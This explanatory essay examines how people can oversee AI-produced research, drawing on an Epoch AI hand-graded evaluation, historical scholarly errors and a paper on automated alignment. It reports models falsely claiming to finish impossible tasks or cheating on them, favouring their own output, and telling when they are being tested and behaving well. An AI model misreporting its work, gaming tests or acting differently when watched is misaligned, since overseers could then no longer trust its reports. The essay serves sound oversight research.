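A proof that passes a computer check can still come with a misleading account of where it came from. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, accepted the mathematics but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof depended on. Judging this required people who knew the earlier papers, and an overseer who had only the Lean file would not have noticed the problem.

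The company in the earlier examples would like a proof that its next model is safe, but nobody has written a formal statement of "safe" that experts would accept. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* calls tasks like proving a theorem crisp, because success is verifiable and experts reliably agree about it, and calls tasks without clear criteria fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph shows a bus, but people are often wrong about others, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one. How quickly people can check proofs therefore doesn't indicate how quickly they would find a mistake in a safety report.

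### Open-ended work graded by hand

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and published the findings on 17 November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026). Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of their employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent.

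The two leading models are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so someone who chose between them by that index would have missed a 17-point difference on this kind of work. Most benchmark questions have answers that a computer can mark. People grading by hand can also judge whether a report answers the question its reader needed answered, but they must know the work well. Epoch's staff were judging tasks they do themselves, an advantage a company would lack if it asked AI agents for research beyond its own staff's abilities.

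The results averaged 82 percent, yet none was acceptable, which makes them hard to review. Errors are harder to spot in a mostly correct report than in a mostly wrong one, because the reviewer has to read closely to the end, and a busy reader may stop once the first few pages check out. The models' weaknesses in research may also not show in a finished report. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. Unlike a false number, a missing idea isn't on the page, so a reader would need to know the field to notice that a better one was left out.

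The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This suggests that if an overseer saved time by having a model choose between its own report and an employee's, the model would sometimes choose the worse one. Using a second model as judge might reduce the bias, but the experiments with panels of judges showed that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Epoch's study covers one organisation's work, so another employer might get different scores. It also measured the models of late 2026, and newer models improve quickly on older ones. The gap between the benchmark scores and the hand grades may outlast the grades, since developers can train models to do well on anything a computer can mark.

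### How an AI system differs from a lone scholar

Kircher and Newbold made their mistakes in public and mostly in good faith. An AI system's mistakes may be harder to find, for reasons that *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives in discussing safety research done by AI. Those reasons apply even if the AI is not plotting against anyone.

Training may select for errors that reviewers miss, because rewarding a model for approval discourages only the mistakes that people notice. Human scholars also want approval, but this selection is much weaker for them. Newbold did not send Manly thousands of decipherments and adjust his method each time until Manly stopped objecting, so his errors were still the kind Manly could find.

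AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might write a test of whether a model is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own, and save it in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model sees the file name, it can tell that it is being tested, and its good behaviour is then weak evidence that it is not scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer used to human mistakes might check the statistics but not the file names.

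An AI may eventually make an argument that no person can follow, because it uses concepts people lack or patterns learned from more data than anyone could read. Newbold's method was complicated, but Friedman and Manly could follow it and show what was wrong with it. If nobody can follow an argument, adding reviewers will not help unless its conclusion leads to a prediction they can test.

A company that runs thousands of copies of one model also has no real equivalent of a lone scholar. Suppose ten of its papers each triple the odds that the next model is safe. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would reduce the chance that it is unsafe to about one in 59,000. But suppose all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a one in ten chance that the theory is wrong. If the papers are worthless in that case, the risk is about one in 20. Even if each paper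 is careful and accurate about its own uncertainty, multiplying the results as if they were independent would badly understate the risk.

Some current models also misreport their own work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites tests with impossible programming tasks, in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent. Because these tasks had no honest way to succeed, the results should not be taken as rates for ordinary work. But with an uncheckable question, as with an impossible task, the honest answer may be that the agent could not do it.

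Overseers can also run an AI again with no memory of its previous answer, which no critic could do with a scholar. Manly could compare Newbold's repeated attempts at one text only because Newbold's papers happened to include them. A company can get 100 fresh attempts at the same question in an afternoon and see how widely the answers differ.

Staff can question an AI agent for as long as they like. Smith never explained in detail how he had produced the Book of Abraham, and Kircher kept his Arabic manuscript to himself. An agent can be required to save every search, file and failed attempt, and staff can ask about each one. Its explanations may be inaccurate, so the saved records are better evidence than its later answers. Staff can also remove one piece of evidence and rerun the analysis to see whether the conclusion depended on it, which they could not do with a scholar who had already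 read everything.

Readers who cannot check an AI's output can test the AI on cases with known answers. Manly could have sent Newbold a sentence in Newbold's own cipher, but Newbold might have refused, and one test would not have measured how often he was wrong. A company can give an AI thousands of such cases. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would show which kinds of error each method of review misses.

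It also suggests using research finished after the model's training data ends. The researchers know the results, which are not in the training data, so the finished project can serve as a held-out text. No one could have tested Champollion this way, because a scholar cannot forget a discovery in order to be tested on it. Such projects match real research better than planted errors, which reflect what the people planting them thought might go wrong. But they still come from problems that people could solve, and the model may do worse on problems that nobody has solved.
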